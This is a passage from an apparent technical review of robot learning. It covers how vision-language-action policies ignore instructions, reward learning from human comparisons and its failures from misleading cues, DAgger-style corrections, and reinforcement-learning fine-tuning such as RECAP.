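*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests models by paraphrasing instructions, asking for a different task, or changing the objects, their positions or the surroundings. Models that scored above 90% on the LIBERO benchmark scored close to zero when the task or the positions changed. In a separate test, a policy trained to put salad dressing in a basket made nearly the same movement when given the instruction "xxx".

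In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that rewritten instructions lowered success by an average of 25.3 percentage points across ten models. This was the second-smallest drop among seven kinds of change, but it is weak evidence that the models understood language, because OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, did about as well with a blank instruction on one of LIBERO's four sets of tasks. When Fei and colleagues changed the requested object, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to fetch the original object.

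In *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the results without instructions vary a lot between models.

| Success on LIBERO | With instruction | Without | Without, Goal tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |

The ten Goal tasks all take place in the same scene, so the image doesn't show which task the person wants. A policy that always performed the same task would succeed 10% of the time, and two of the models succeeded at almost exactly that rate.

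Fang and colleagues also wrote new, feasible instructions for familiar scenes, a test they call LIBERO-CF. π0.5 carried out the new instruction in 13.2% of attempts and did the task it had learned for that scene in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. Later benchmarks test more variations, and *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tests each model in 13,200 altered attempts.

### Finding the object and reaching elsewhere

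π0 does use language, since it lost most of its success without an instruction. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six VLAs for a different object in a familiar scene and examined where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT and two others went to the object from the scene's original task. π0, a π0 variant and usually π0.5 went to the place where the requested object had stood during training. For these three, the instruction seems to have selected a remembered place. Asked for the mug, such a robot would reach to the left of the laptop, where the mug stood in training, even with the mug in plain view on the right. When the request changed, success rates ranged from 5.9% for SmolVLA to 29.6% for π0.5.

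π0.5 often did locate the object, though. Inside the network, the object's name was linked most strongly to the image patches that showed it, even after it had moved. Words can influence π0.5's movements by two routes. They can change how the network processes the image, which then guides the action, or they can affect the action directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn, in 200 attempts with moved objects. The unaltered model reached the right object 29 times. With the image route blocked, it never did. With the direct route blocked, it did so 64 times.

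So the image route guided the arm to the object, while the direct route pulled it back to the object's old position. Without the direct route, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts in the original scenes. Both routes led to the same place in those scenes, so ordinary tests couldn't reveal the conflict.

### Why the words carry so little information

People usually record only a few tasks in each scene, so the scene alone often predicts the task. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. The whole scene is a misleading cue here, like the dashboard light that predicted braking.

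*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an instruction adds by the mutual information between the words and the action, given the image:

$$I(a;\ell\mid o)=H(a\mid o)-H(a\mid o,\ell)$$

$H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the action, in bits. Suppose each recording shows a person at a desk either moving the mug or closing the laptop, and treat each task as a single action. If both are equally common, the instruction adds one bit. If 99% of the recordings show the mug, it adds 0.08 bits, and a policy that ignores it and always moves the mug is right 99% of the time. If all of them show the mug, the instruction adds nothing. More recordings in the same proportions don't change these amounts.

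Fang and colleagues tested the effect of the scene by removing the object used in the original task. Average success on the new instructions rose from 20% to 40% across three models.

### Making the words matter

One remedy is to pair the same image with several instructions that require different actions. Glossop and colleagues do this without new recordings. They use Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate alternatives to what the robot did at certain moments in an existing recording, such as turning left towards a door instead of right towards a hallway. Gemini also outputs a simple command for each alternative, such as "turn left", and a small policy that reliably follows such commands generates the movement. This method supplies an alternative action, which ARC's penalty for ignoring contradictory text does not.

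The added examples roughly doubled a real robot's success on 27 navigation instructions. They also doubled a real arm's success at handling objects on a table with other objects around. Without the other objects, the arm did about equally well with or without the added examples, as expected when the task can be inferred from the scene alone. Human judges found only about 70% of the alternative labels correct, and some of the imagined movements would have caused a collision. There are also no images of what the robot would have seen after taking the alternative action.

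Other remedies work while the robot is running. Fang and colleagues have the policy predict an action with the instruction and another without it, then exaggerate the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

If the instruction shifts the gripper's predicted target by 4 cm and $\omega$ is 1.5, the robot shifts it by 6 cm. On LIBERO-CF, this scaling raised π0.5's success rate from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when a separately trained model made the prediction without the instruction.

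But exaggerating the effect of the words also exaggerates the robot's tendency to reach for remembered places. When Zhang and colleagues moved a can of alphabet soup, this method cut correct reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50. They instead strengthen the image route and remove the direct route. This raised π0.5's success on tasks with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8% without further training, while its success on the original tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. The change didn't help with barbecue sauce, because π0.5 had never properly linked that name to the bottle. When the request changed instead of the object's position, success rose only from 29.6% to 34.3%.

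Improving one kind of grounding can also weaken another. *APT* (2026) pretrains the part of the policy that generates movements. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it reached newly requested objects slightly more often than π0.5 (50.1% against 44.6%), but moved objects less often (54.9% against 62.6%).

Broader training seems to help more. In π0.7's training data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When asked to do the reverse, π0.7 did much better than Physical Intelligence's earlier models. It could also move food from the microwave back to the fridge, the opposite of what it had learned, but it depended on subgoal images to do this. The LIBERO policies had finished their training on a small set of scenes with few tasks each, so their scores probably exaggerate how often a broadly trained robot ignores its instructions.

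### What is hard to put into words

Even a policy that follows every word needs information that instructions rarely contain. Ai and colleagues note that "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grasp the handle, and that the look of a cleanly folded T-shirt is hard to describe. A subgoal image can show both, but not how hard to squeeze. The word "gently" doesn't specify that either, because it means a different force for an egg than for a jar lid. A demonstration often conveys force better than a sentence does, provided that the equipment records it, as ALOHA's did.

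π0.7's quality score gets around the problem of describing a neat fold, because an annotator can give it a 5 without explaining why. But the score reflects the annotators' idea of neatness, and an owner with narrow shelves may want a different fold. That owner may struggle to describe it, yet easily point to the better of two folded shirts.

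## What do human judgements of better and worse add?

A preference comparison is a judgement that one attempt is better than another, such as when a robot's owner points to the better of two folded shirts. The owner doesn't need to fold well or know how to steer a robot. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* describes using such comparisons to tune the gait of a robotic leg exoskeleton. Its users could hardly have demonstrated the right gait by steering the motors, but they could feel which of two gaits was more comfortable.

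People can also compare bad attempts. The mug recordings contain no spills, so they don't show whether spilling coffee on the desk is better than spilling it on the laptop. Someone who watches a robot do both can quickly say which is better. A comparison also rules out the all-zero reward, which fits any demonstration. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that this reward can't explain why one attempt ranks above another.

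### From answers to scores

The standard model of such answers, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each attempt a score and assumes that people usually choose the higher one:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}$$

$R(A)$ is the total reward over all the steps of attempt $A$. If $A$ scores 2 and $B$ scores 1, people choose $A$ with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, because only the difference matters. A difference of 3 raises it to 0.95.

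A neural network learns the scores by assigning a reward to each step, and training adjusts these rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose the network gives $A$ a score of 1 and $B$ a score of 2, but the person chose $A$. The network gave that choice a probability of 0.27, so the penalty is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Swapping the scores would reduce the penalty to 0.31. Nobody rates individual steps, but if people keep choosing attempts with an upright mug, the network can fit their choices by giving more reward to steps where the mug is upright.

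People sometimes press the wrong button. Under the formula, someone would choose the worse of two attempts 10 points apart only once in about 22,000 comparisons, so a single slip could distort the scores badly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which raises the probability of that slip to about 5%.

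Reinforcement learning trained the simulated robots to maximise the predicted reward. Meanwhile, contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips from the robots' latest attempts, and the reward network kept updating to fit their answers. The main robot experiments used 700 answers per task, or 35 to 58 minutes of human time at three to five seconds per answer. About an hour of feedback was also enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand.

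### Choosing the question

A comparison with two possible answers provides at most one bit of information, so telling 1,000 candidate reward functions apart takes at least ten answers, even if the person never makes a mistake. Mistakes increase the number needed. If two candidates are equally likely, and the person picks the attempt that the correct one favours only 73% of the time, an answer provides about 0.16 bits. Comparisons are easier to give than demonstrations, but Bıyık notes that a robot may need more of them.

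A robot can reduce the number by choosing its questions. In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues proposed volume removal, which looks for questions whose answers would exclude as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. Bıyık's group later chose the question that maximizes

$$I(q;\omega)=H(q)-\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(q\mid\omega)\big]$$

Here $q$ is the person's answer, $\omega$ is the set of parameters of the reward function, and $H$ is again uncertainty in bits. The answer should be hard for the robot to predict, which makes $H(q)$ large, but easy for the person to give, which makes the subtracted term small. Two nearly identical mug paths make a bad question because the answer would be random whatever the person wanted.

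On the rearranged desk from earlier, the robot could ask which of the two free spots is better. If the person is equally likely to want the mug on the left or away from the laptop, and answers reliably, the answer provides one full bit of information. According to Bıyık, the method was ten times as data-efficient as earlier ones such as volume removal. It also lets people answer "about the same" and gives the robot a rule for when to stop asking.

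Christiano and colleagues used a cruder rule to choose which pairs people would compare. They trained several reward networks and picked the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

### Doing better than the teacher

Suppose three people carry the mug and spill 30, 20 and 10 ml of coffee. A cloned policy would learn to spill somewhere in that range. If someone also ranks the attempts, a reward that falls with every millilitre spilled fits the ranking, and the policy that maximises that reward spills nothing.

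Brown and colleagues tested this idea with a method called T-REX. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, they used between 9 and 24 poor demonstrations, ranked from worst to best. They cut random 50-step pieces from pairs of demonstrations and labelled the piece from the higher-ranked demonstration as better, although a bad demonstration can contain a good stretch. They fitted the reward to 5,000 such pairs and trained a policy on it, adding a small penalty for using force. Across simulated robots and Atari games, the policies often performed more than twice as well as the best demonstration.

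The robot demonstrations came from a program at different stages of its training and were ranked by the true reward, so these results don't show how well ordinary people's rankings would work. The robot tasks also favour extrapolation, because running faster is always better, which isn't true of handling a mug. If the three mug attempts had taken 30, 20 and 10 seconds and the fastest had ranked highest, extrapolating from them would favour an attempt lasting one second, which may be too fast.

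Demonstrations and comparisons can also be combined. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes how Ibarz and colleagues first trained a policy on demonstrations, then counted every demonstration as better than any attempt by the policy. Brown and colleagues report that the resulting policies often performed much worse than the demonstrator, despite thousands of comparisons. They attribute this to a part of the training that favours the demonstrator's own actions.

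In *Robot See, Robot Do*, Mehta (2025) turns each demonstration into comparisons by slightly distorting the path and training a reward network to prefer the original. Physical corrections and ordinary comparisons train the same network. In a test with 500 simulated users, who each gave one demonstration and answered ten questions, the method beat an earlier one, DemPref, when DemPref's list of features lacked something the user cared about. A network that learns its own features therefore seems most useful when engineers can't list everything that matters.

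### Good predictions, bad behaviour

A reward function can predict people's judgements very well and still produce terrible behaviour. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward functions for three simulated tasks, using 52,326 computer-generated comparisons for each task. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

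| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the robot's spoon almost always approached the mouth from the front. Let $d$ be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, negative if the spoon is behind it. The right reward for position is $-|d|$, but $-d$ gives the same values when the spoon is in front. At 20 cm behind the mouth, $-|d|$ is −20 and $-d$ is +20. The learned reward had roughly this flaw, so it encouraged the robot to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun because fast joint movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data.

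These failures came from the learned rewards, not from poor practice. The rewards scored the bad policies higher than the good ones, so the bad policies had done what they were trained to do. Reinforcement learning can find high scores in situations that nobody compared.

The number of comparisons also makes the data look more varied than they are, since 52,326 is exactly the number of pairs that 324 attempts can form. If none of those attempts has the spoon behind the head, comparing every pair can't reveal that mistake.

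In another feeding test, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward network could observe the food, but 4.0% when it couldn't. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so the problem was in learning the reward.

Tien and colleagues tried several remedies. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped a lot in the reaching task. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the robot needs. For scratching, more data and larger networks failed, but an input that directly indicated a successful scratch greatly improved the results. A penalty for straying from the training data backfired because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too.

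Comparisons collected during training look more promising. Once the robot starts moving the spoon behind somebody's head, a person can compare that attempt with a normal one and judge it worse, which contradicts the faulty reward. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training kept policies from exploiting weaknesses in the reward. On a real robot, though, somebody has to watch for those attempts and stop the dangerous ones.

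### Adding words to a comparison

A person who prefers one of two robot paths for carrying a mug may care about speed or about distance from a laptop, and the choice alone doesn't show which. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), people instead watch one attempt and say how it should change, for example "move farther from the stove".

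The method first learns what such sentences mean from pairs of recorded attempts, each with a sentence describing the difference. One network turns an attempt into a list of numbers $\phi$, another turns the sentence into a list $\psi$, and training aligns $\psi$ with the change in $\phi$ from one attempt to the other. In a simplified version with two numbers, speed and distance from the stove, an attempt might be (0.4, 0.2) and the sentence (0, 0.5), meaning the same speed but farther from the stove. Adding them gives an imagined attempt at (0.4, 0.7), and the reward network is trained to give it a higher reward than the real one.

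A person's choice of what to mention is also informative. Someone who mentions the stove could have asked for more speed instead, so the network also learns to prefer the imagined attempt over the ones that other sentences would have produced.

Yang and colleagues compared language feedback with comparisons, using ten people and a real robot arm that had to take a spoon off a wall without passing over a pan. Each person gave 20 answers with each method. Participants' ratings averaged 23.9% higher for language, and each language answer took 11.3% less time, including typing. Nine people found language time-efficient, against one for comparisons, but eight found comparisons convenient, against six for language. The robot chose from a small set of recorded attempts, and it could use feedback only about objects from its earlier training. Hirota and colleagues extended the work in 2025 so that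 the robot also chooses its questions.

People can also give a reason in words for each comparison, which could help with the wrong cues that Tien and colleagues found. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot should handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for picking up cubes, the larger one is always red, so a reward for choosing red fits every answer. The reason "the cube is larger" defines a direction in the network's description of an attempt. The part of the description along that direction is trained to explain the person's answer, and the rest is trained to score both attempts equally.

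After the researchers swapped the colours, a reward trained only on the picking task predicted 54% of the answers correctly. Adding a placing task, in which the larger cube was always blue, raised this to 60%, and adding reasons raised it to 82%. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, accuracy was still 78%. With camera images and a slightly different pair of tasks, accuracy was 17% without reasons and 71% with them. Since 17% is far below chance, the reward trained without reasons must have been following the colour.

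Reasons helped in some tasks but not all, and a computer generated all the answers and reasons. Real people may give vague reasons or mention only one of several things they care about.

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people name the qualities on which they compare a robot's attempts. Suppose a robot moves toast with its gripper fingers in one attempt, which is unhygienic, and uses a spatula but drops the toast in another. It is hard to say which attempt is better overall, but easy to say which is more hygienic and which is more careful. A single reward network takes a video and the name of a quality, and scores the attempt on that quality. The policy then learns to copy all the attempts, with their scores as an extra input. When the robot is used, the policy is given high target scores, much as π0.7 is given a request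 for quality 5.

On four real-robot tasks, this method beat the next best by an average of 38 percentage points. For the toast task, people watched 295 pairs of attempts and gave 1,477 judgements under 41 labels. Each judgement took less time than an overall comparison because people could make several from one viewing.

The simulated results were more mixed. When rearranging objects, the method succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% when learning from overall preferences with the same number of answers, a difference well within the margin of error. It had a clearer advantage on a task with two pegs. The data showed fast placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. Because the method kept speed separate from location, the policy learned to place a nut quickly on the right, which nobody had demonstrated.

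### Reward models for many robots

Fitting a new reward for every chore would take a lot of human time. General reward models instead take a video of any robot and its instruction, and estimate how well the attempt is going. Many are trained on successful demonstrations, with a frame halfway through labelled as 50% complete. This labelling doesn't work for failed attempts. If a robot carries a mug almost to a tray and drops it, there is no obvious percentage for each frame, but the robot clearly did worse than one that succeeded.

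*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons to learn from such failures. The training data contain over a million attempts by people and 21 kinds of robot. A program creates the comparisons by pairing a success with a failure, an attempt at the requested task with one at another task, or a normal video with one that runs partly backwards.

Liang and colleagues measured how well the model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in new scenes. On their scale, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means the model put as many pairs in the wrong order as in the right one. Training only on progress labels gave a score of 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts to the training data raised it to 0.64.

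The model also improved a real robot's behaviour. The VLA π0 succeeded in 20% of attempts at a simple task. After at most 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards, it succeeded in 85%, compared with 55% after practice with another reward model, RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the maximum reward for picking up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward brought no improvement. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the percentages are uncertain, but most of the gaps are large.

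Robometer receives only images, so it can't detect a weak grip until the mug visibly slips. It may also score rare kinds of failure incorrectly. Because people didn't make the comparisons it was trained on, it learns what completing a task looks like, but not which of two successful folds an owner would prefer.

Another way to save human time is to let a vision-language model answer the questions. These models are slow and often give no preference when two attempts look alike. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the model only for pairs it can probably tell apart. The robots start practising with a reward that the model helped to create and later switch to one learned from its comparisons. Average success was 88.9%, 23.3 percentage points above the baselines, and a real two-armed robot learned three tasks this way. But a model can't take the owner's narrow shelves into account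 unless somebody mentions them. *VLP* (2025), which trains a model to make such judgements, notes that wrong answers become more likely when the instruction gives too little detail about the goal.

Comparisons can also train a VLA without a separate practice stage. GRAPE (2024) learns from preferences between whole attempts, including failed ones. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that this is impractical outside a laboratory because the paired attempts must start under the same conditions. Someone would have to return every object to exactly the same place before each attempt.

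### When people disagree

The standard model assumes that all the answers come from one set of preferences with some random mistakes. Suppose two people share the desk, and one strongly prefers the mug on the left and the other on the right. If both answer equally often, the model gives the two spots the same score, as if neither person had a preference. If the first person gives 60% of the answers, the model finds a slight preference for the left, which describes neither of them.

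Bıyık's group fits several reward functions at once, using rankings of more than two options. A longer ranking helps because it all comes from one person and so shows which preferences go together. The robot still has to work out whose preferences apply at the moment, and what to do when people with different preferences are present together.

Even one person's answers can seem inconsistent. Murray (2025), in *Scaling Human Supervision for Robot Manipulation*, notes that answers may depend on context. Someone might prefer the slower path when the mug is full and the faster one when it is empty. If the reward network can't distinguish a full mug from an empty one, it treats this sensible preference as noise.

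Consistent errors are as much of a problem with human judgements as with demonstrations. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from such judgements, warns that the standard model can infer the wrong preferences when people's mistakes aren't random. For example, somebody judging short clips might favour quick movements because they look confident, without noticing that the robot's grip is loose.

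Comparisons also come too late to prevent a mistake. The person has to let both attempts finish before saying which was better, even if one was obviously going wrong after two seconds. Someone standing next to the robot could have taken the controls at that point and shown it what to do instead.

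## What do corrections and practice add?

When a robot starts to tip a mug and a person takes the controls, the person shows it what to do in a situation it created itself. The original recordings lacked such examples. Engineers can collect these corrections and train the policy to copy them. They can also let the robot practise, score its attempts and make the successful behaviour more likely. Recent systems usually do both, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes.

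### Labelling the robot's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed the classic method for collecting corrections, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). It works in rounds:

1. An expert does the task, and a first policy learns to copy the recordings.
2. The policy does the task by itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert gives the right action for every state that the policy reached.
4. These pairs join all the earlier data, and a new policy learns from the whole collection. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

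In step 3 the expert's answers don't steer the robot. If the mug drifts towards the laptop, it keeps drifting, and the expert labels each position along the way with the movement that would bring it back.

To see why the loss now grows only in proportion to the horizon, imagine a rollout in which the policy acts for the first few steps and the expert finishes the job. Handing over one step later matters only if the policy picks a wrong action at that extra step, and a wrong action costs at most $u$. Moving the handover from the start of the task to the end takes $T$ such changes, so

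$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}u\,\varepsilon_t\;=\;uT\varepsilon$$

Here $J$ is the total cost, $\pi^*$ is the expert, $\varepsilon_t$ is the policy's chance of an error at step $t$ on the states it reaches by itself, and $\varepsilon$ is the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over all steps. For the mug task, with $T=500$, $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $u=3$, the policy loses at most 1.5 steps, compared with about 125 under the quadratic bound for plain cloning.

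DAgger is designed to make $\varepsilon$ small by training on the states that the policy itself reaches. When a policy reaches unfamiliar states, DAgger adds them to the data and trains the next policy on them too. Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, at least one of the policies does almost as well on its own states as the best single policy could have done on the states from all the rounds. This helps only if some policy can fit the expert's answers in those states, and Gao and colleagues point out that the result gives no guarantee about performance with limited data.

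The bound also assumes that the expert can recover quickly. If the mug is a few centimetres off course, a person can bring it back within a few steps, so $u$ is small. But if the coffee has already spilled into the keyboard, one wrong action has ruined the rest of the task, so $u$ is about as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. In each round, a person supplied the steering for one lap, about 1,000 images. Plain cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and included no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. Its expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recordings never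 showed how to get unstuck.

### When to take over

A person steering a robot with a joystick adjusts each movement to the effect of the last one. DAgger removes most of that feedback because the robot doesn't act on the person's inputs. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) note in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that this may lower the quality of the data. In HG-DAgger, a version that Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, the person watches the robot, takes control when it is in trouble, and hands control back once that is safe. The policy learns from the person's actions while in control.

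People often take over from a robot late because they are distracted or want to see whether it recovers. Zhu and colleagues describe a robot vehicle that veers off its path while the expert waits until just before it hits a tree. The recording teaches the policy how to avoid trees at the last moment, but perhaps not how to stay on the path, so the vehicle will need rescuing again. In a test on a simulated humanoid, with a program acting as the expert and data sets of equal size, the average reward was 4,165 with prompt takeovers, 3,714 with moderately late ones and 3,343 with very late ones.

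A late takeover is still evidence that something went wrong earlier. Zhu and colleagues therefore ask people to rate how late they were on a four-point scale, and train a cost function to rate the stretch before a takeover as worse than one that needed no takeover. On a simulated highway with human experts, 34% of drives with their method ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. At a simulated intersection, the improvement was much smaller, from 45% to 40%.

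Takeovers can also come too early. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied only the moment of takeover in a simulated task of opening a drawer and grasping an object in an unfamiliar pose. Every policy trained on the same number of expert actions. The success rate after retraining was 42% when the expert took over immediately and 78% when the expert waited until step 80. With early takeovers, much of the data covered opening the drawer, which the policy could already do.

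In 12 of 15 simulated comparisons, robots learned less from expert takeovers that began only after a failure than from the same amount of expert data in complete, ordinary demonstrations. A fixed rule took the person's place in these tests, though, and an attentive human might step in sooner. In TimelyDAgger, the robot asks for help when its internal features stop resembling those from successful demonstrations. It asks sooner next time if the expert starts by undoing its last movement, and later if the expert does what the robot's policy would have done. This method had the highest success rate in 13 of the 15 comparisons.

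### Recording recoveries on purpose

Another option is to stage the mistakes. According to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), most robot data sets still consist largely of successes, and researchers frequently discard the failures. *RESample* (2025) describes a way to find where a policy tends to stray and add examples of straying and recovering. In *EgoRecovery* (2026), people demonstrate recoveries without the robot, which is about ten times as fast as demonstrating them on it. Its tests start from failures closely related to the task, so they don't show whether the skill carries over to other mishaps.

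*Recova* (2026) uses a separate policy for recoveries and gives each recovery its own instruction. For the mug, the instruction might be "stand the mug up". When a person rescues the robot, the rescue becomes training data for this policy, and the robot can try the same recovery by itself next time. The robot's own recoveries become training data only if a check confirms that they restored the scene.

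Public collections of failures and recoveries have also started to appear. *LEAF* (2026) describes a collection of 3,303 simulated attempts, of which 2,260 failed. It includes repairs within an attempt and recoveries in a later one. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) combines teleoperated recoveries with a benchmark that starts policies from failure states. It examines problems such as policies that don't check whether an action worked and recovery that gets worse after repeated failures.

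### Scoring every action

A policy that only copies corrections learns nothing from what the robot did well by itself. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence presented RECAP, a method that uses both. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and the model trained with it.

The robot first attempts the task many times, sometimes alone and sometimes with a person ready to take over. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure. Each step subtracts 1 point from the attempt's score, and a failure subtracts a large extra penalty. A second network, the value function $V$, learns to predict the score for the rest of the attempt, using the camera images and the instruction. For a successful attempt, that score is minus the number of steps left until success.

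The value function makes it possible to score any stretch of an attempt, even in a recording that ended badly. The score, called the advantage, compares the prediction at one moment with the prediction 50 steps later:

$$A = -50 + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the value function predicts 300 remaining steps when a robot reaches for a coffee cup, and 50 steps later it predicts 230. The advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = 20, because the robot did 70 steps' worth of work in 50. If the robot fumbles and the second prediction is 280 instead, the advantage is −30.

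The policy receives this result as an extra line of text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". Amin and colleagues usually set the cut-off so that about 40% of the robot's own data count as positive, so a positive label means roughly that the robot did better than usual. Human corrections always count as positive, on the assumption that people correct well. The policy learns to copy all the data, good and bad, with the labels attached. When the robot is in use, the policy always receives the positive label. This works like π0.7's quality labels, except that a network supplies the label for each moment.

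### Espresso, boxes and laundry

Amin and colleagues first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then on demonstrations of each test task. The table compares the model at that stage with the model after it had also learned from attempts on the robot. Throughput is the number of successes per hour.

| Task | Time limit | Attempts alone | Attempts with corrections | Change |
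|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 in each of two rounds | none | throughput up 50% |
| Varied laundry | 500 s | 450 | 287 | throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Double espresso | 200 s | 414 | 429 | throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Cardboard boxes | 600 s | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | throughput doubled |

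The final model succeeded in about 90% or more of attempts on every task except the varied laundry, which the researchers measured on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. It also made espresso for 13 hours straight. Throughput on the boxes fell after the first round and rose after the second, so the improvement wasn't always steady.

The baselines included the company's earlier models and two established reinforcement learning methods trained on the same T-shirt data. Both methods struggled to improve on the starting point. One reached a reasonable success rate but folded much more slowly.

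### Corrections or practice?

Only the T-shirt task clearly separates the effect of corrections from that of the robot's own attempts, and there the whole 50% gain came from the attempts. The policy already succeeded most of the time, so the gain was largely in speed. By then it was nearly as fast as the people who had taught it, which made useful corrections hard to give. The larger gains on espresso and varied laundry came from attempts and corrections together, and Amin and colleagues report no version trained with only one of the two.

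Another test shows that RECAP can remove a specific fault, but not whether the improvement came from practice alone. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds, it succeeded 97% of the time. The main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without any interventions, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment.

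Amin and colleagues give reasons to expect little from corrections alone: a takeover disrupts the task, its quality varies even among experts, and it can't easily improve subtle things such as overall speed. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) has the best numbers on this. It compares three kinds of training, all starting from π0.5, on eight real-robot tasks, with 30 trials for each.

| Successes out of 30 | Demonstrations | With corrections (HG-DAgger) | With practice and corrections |
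|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a toy egg | 16 | 18 | 30 |
| Inserting a flower | 14 | 24 | 30 |
| Scooping sweets | 22 | 28 | 30 |
| Pool shot | 23 | 14 | 30 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 20.5 | 22.1 | 30 |

Copying corrections added 1.6 successes on average, while practice with corrections added 9.5. Performance on the pool shot got worse with corrections alone, perhaps because the shot depends on hitting the ball at exactly the right speed, which is hard to demonstrate by taking over with a controller halfway through. Practice took an average of 19 minutes of robot time per task. Thirty successes in 30 trials is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10% on any one task, but 240 consecutive successes across the eight tasks is strong evidence of reliability under the test conditions.

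In this method, π0.5 proposes several action chunks, a small second network adjusts them, and a third network estimates which candidate is most likely to lead to success. The robot carries out that one, and π0.5 learns to copy what the robot did. A person can overwrite any part of a chunk during training.

The experiments don't test the same method on real robots without corrections. In *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer*, Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026) used it in simulation, with no corrections and no demonstrations of the five test tasks. π0.5 started at 40–60% success. On one of the tasks, it ended between 88% and 95%, depending on which layer of its action-generating part they trained. Practice can work without a person correcting the robot, at least in a simulator, where failures do no damage and the robot can make as many attempts as it needs.

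### Missing ingredient or polish?

Vedder expects practice to follow large-scale imitation and thinks practice is the main thing robots lack. Amin and colleagues take a similar view, calling reinforcement learning perhaps the most direct path to performance good enough for real use. The results on the eight tasks support them, since the robot failed almost a third of the time when it learned from demonstrations alone.

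Practice also helped robots learn a kind of skill that their original training lacked. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Vision-Language-Action Models via Reinforced Fine Tuning* (2026) studies pairs of robots whose models had learned mostly from robots working alone. Three stages of training, the last two using the robots' own attempts, raised the average success rate by 23.1 and 16.4 percentage points in two simulators and by 44 points on real robots.

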